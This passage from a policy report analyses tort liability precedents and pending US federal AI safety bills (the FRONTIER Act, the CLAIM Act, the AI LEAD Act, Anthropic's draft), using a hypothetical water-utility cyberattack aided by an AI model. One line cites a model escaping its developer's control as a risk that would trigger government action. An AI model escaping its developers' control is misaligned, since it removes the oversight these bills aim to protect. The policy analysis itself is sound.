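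*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not prohibit the method. The Court upheld her award by six votes to three. The law on prescription drugs had no clause like the one for devices, and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the agency's permission. The majority added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits uncover hidden dangers.

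The two products were similarly dangerous and the FDA had examined them with similar care, but Congress had written different statutes for them. An AI testing law could therefore preserve or eliminate the hospital's claim, depending on a sentence that few people notice when the law passes.

A clause in the statute that preserves lawsuits may not be enough to keep liability either. Federal car safety law provided that meeting federal standards did not exempt a manufacturer from ordinary tort liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal agency deliberately let developers choose among several safeguards, Tarn could argue that a jury could not hold it liable for failing to use a particular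 one.

#### Michigan's drug immunity

For almost three decades, Michigan gave drug makers more protection from liability than federal law did. Under a 1995 statute, a drug maker was not liable if the FDA had approved the drug and its label, unless the company had bribed an official or misled the agency. In 2004 a federal appeals court made the second exception nearly useless by ruling that patients could not rely on it unless the FDA itself had found the fraud. In 2011 a Michigan court applied the immunity to the state's own attempt to recover what it had spent on Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had withdrawn over heart risks. Legislators repealed the immunity in 2023, effective early 2024.

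No well-known study isolates the effect of Michigan's law on drug safety, and one would be hard to design. Michigan has about 3% of the country's population, and companies sell the same pills in every state, so one state's immunity would hardly change how they test. The law mostly affected who paid for injuries. A liability shield for AI in a single state would probably work the same way, because Tarn would release one model everywhere and still face lawsuits elsewhere.

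Better evidence comes from small aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies. Since 1994, federal law has protected their manufacturers from most suits over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that planes became less likely to crash once they passed that age. Pilots and owners seemed to take more care when they could no longer expect damages from the manufacturer. The finding provides little evidence about how manufacturers behave, because they had built those planes long before. It also depends on victims being able to protect themselves, and people who drink a city's tap water can't do much about the security of an AI model.

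### Should tort law lead or support?

Weil wants both tort law and regulation, as do van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, but they disagree about which should have the larger role. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a supporting role. Courts can act before legislators do and can cover dangers that a statute misses, but they usually act after someone is hurt, and judges and juries have to decide technical questions without much expertise. Weil wants liability to have the larger role because it doesn't require an official to know which precautions are best. A developer that must pay for the risks it creates has a reason to find those precautions itself.

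Weil's argument is persuasive about knowledge, but it depends on the changes to liability law he proposes. Until legislators adopt most of them, tort law is better suited to a supporting role.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has proposed that judges deciding whether federal approval of a drug or device blocks a claim should check the record for whether the agency examined the risk in question. Approval would count for much more if the agency had considered that risk. She has also argued that product liability suits bring out information that regulators can use.

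Sharkey's test would suit AI better than a blanket rule. If an assessor had examined how Tarn's model might be used against water systems and found the safeguards adequate, a court would have a reason to defer to that finding. If nobody had looked, the victims could proceed with their claim. Tarn would then want thorough testing, because it would be protected only for dangers that someone had examined. But under the current proposals, private assessors, not officials, would do most of the examining, and a judge might reasonably trust them less.

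Her point about information can be true even if, as Ramakrishnan expects, the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks at all. Lawsuits uncover existing documents, but they also give companies a reason not to create them. A mandate can resolve this conflict by requiring companies to create the documents, which victims can then demand in court. This is probably the strongest argument for combining mandatory testing with liability, although Tarn's lawyers would still care how the company worded its reports. Having an independent assessor write the reports reduces that problem.

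### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal attempt to require safety work without shielding developers from liability. Its text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by their size over the previous three years. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would have to write and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework, which California does not do.

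Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months, including on models that the company uses only internally. A developer that broke these rules would owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The bill requires a framework to explain how the developer assesses each model for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't list particular tests. The Under Secretary's rules would determine how much testing that involves. The verification organisation would then judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

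This standard is weaker than negligence in one important way. Suppose Tarn's model brings $5 billion of benefits and creates $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that harm. The model meets the standard without the safeguard because its benefits outweigh its risk. In a negligence case, the victims could argue that a careful company would have spent $10 million to prevent $500 million of expected harm. Keeping lawsuits would therefore fill a gap in the bill's test.

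Unlike SB 53's, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes providing help with a "cyber weapon" when that help isn't publicly available, even if a person directs the attack. That could bring the waterworks attack within the statute and make it easier for the victims to use a breach as proof of negligence.

#### A shield for the assessors

The bill's section on verification protects verification organisations from lawsuits, but not developers. A licensed organisation would be immune under federal and state law from claims over a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had assessed. If the model killed or seriously injured someone, the victim or their representative could sue the organisation only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An organisation that had followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful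 misconduct as a matter of law. A company that lost only property could not sue the organisation at all. Trahan's office left this immunity out of its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill.

There is a reasonable case for protecting the testing organisations from lawsuits. An organisation earning a few million dollars a year could never pay the waterworks victims' $800 million claim, and few people would take the job if one missed flaw could ruin them. But the organisations would still depend on fees from the companies they assess, and the protection would remove one reason not to go easy on those companies. In place of lawsuits, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

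The immunity might also reduce the compensation victims get from Tarn. Some states lower the damages a defendant owes when someone else was partly at fault, and some of those do so even if the victim can't sue that other person. If a jury found Tarn 70% responsible and its assessor 30%, the victims could lose the assessor's 30%.

#### What happens to state law

Trahan's office says the clause barring new state obligations on developers targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ordinary negligence claims should survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws and the clause doesn't mention damages. States might even be able to adopt strict liability for AI.

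Tarn would still have an argument, because the clause covers any "other requirement" and the Supreme Court treated a jury verdict as a requirement in *Riegel*. If the waterworks victims said that a careful company would have hired a second outside evaluator, Tarn could reply that a verdict for them would impose a new auditing obligation. The clause that preserves general laws probably defeats that reply, but because of *Geier*, Congress could remove doubt by adding that compliance with the act is evidence of care and not a defence.

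The revision that Trahan outlined in November would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast notes that the revision leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective, which could be difficult when one law requires more frequent audits and another deeper ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan has published no full text, so it isn't clear whether the assessors would keep their immunity.

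### Power to stop a model

Several federal proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, which lawsuits can rarely do in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts generally could not review it until the Secretary issued a final order. The fine for ignoring an order would be up to $10 million a day per violation. At that rate, Tarn would owe $750 million after 75 days, which is the fine that would have made it run the $1 billion tests. The same section would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds.

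Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would expressly require developers to test their models and submit to regular outside reviews. Before acting against a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts mentions no change to tort liability.

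Senate negotiators have considered a broader power, according to a September Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft under discussion among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests, but Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

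The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This might answer Tarn's argument that it owed the waterworks victims no duty, but only if victims could rely on the new duty in court. If only a federal agency could enforce it, and the bill also displaced state tort law, victims could be worse off than they are now. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

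### Separate bills for liability

Some legislators have put testing and liability in separate bills. In September 2025, Hawley introduced a bill for government testing and, with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, which doesn't require testing. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against the businesses that develop or deploy them, so victims would no longer have to wait for state courts to decide whether software is a product. States could still adopt stronger protections.

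Similarly, Trahan released a draft bill in October 2026, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as creating claims against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. A company in Hugging Face's position could benefit directly. The waterworks victims might too, if the final text covered people hurt by a hack as well as the owners of the hacked system.

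Separate bills on testing and liability are easier to draft and may attract different supporters, but Congress could pass one without the other. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn would combine a compulsory federal programme for evaluating advanced AI with developer liability and a federal right to sue.

The outline that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November covers only regulation. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could go further. The announcement doesn't mention lawsuits by victims, so ordinary tort law would presumably continue to apply.

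| | Status in early December 2026 | Requires testing? | Changes liability? | Displaces state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI LEAD Act** | Introduced in 2025; not passed | No | Yes, a federal product liability claim | Only where it conflicts; states can go further |
| **FRONTIER Act, July text** | Introduced in the House; under revision | Yes, through federal framework rules and outside assessment | Not for developers; near-immunity for assessors | Yes, on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
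| **FRONTIER Act, November revision** | Outline only | Yes, with added audits of AI that helps build AI | Not reported | Only less protective laws |
| **Senate negotiators' draft** | No published text by mid-September | Probably; who tests was in dispute | A duty of care; who could enforce it is unclear | Yes |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Private draft | Yes | None reported | Yes, in part |
| **CLAIM Act** | Draft published in October | None reported | Yes, claims over hacking by AI agents | Not reported |
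| **Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline** | Outline only | Safety frameworks and outside checks; details to come | None announced | No; states can go further |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI package ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even with Democrats in control of both chambers, a bill will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
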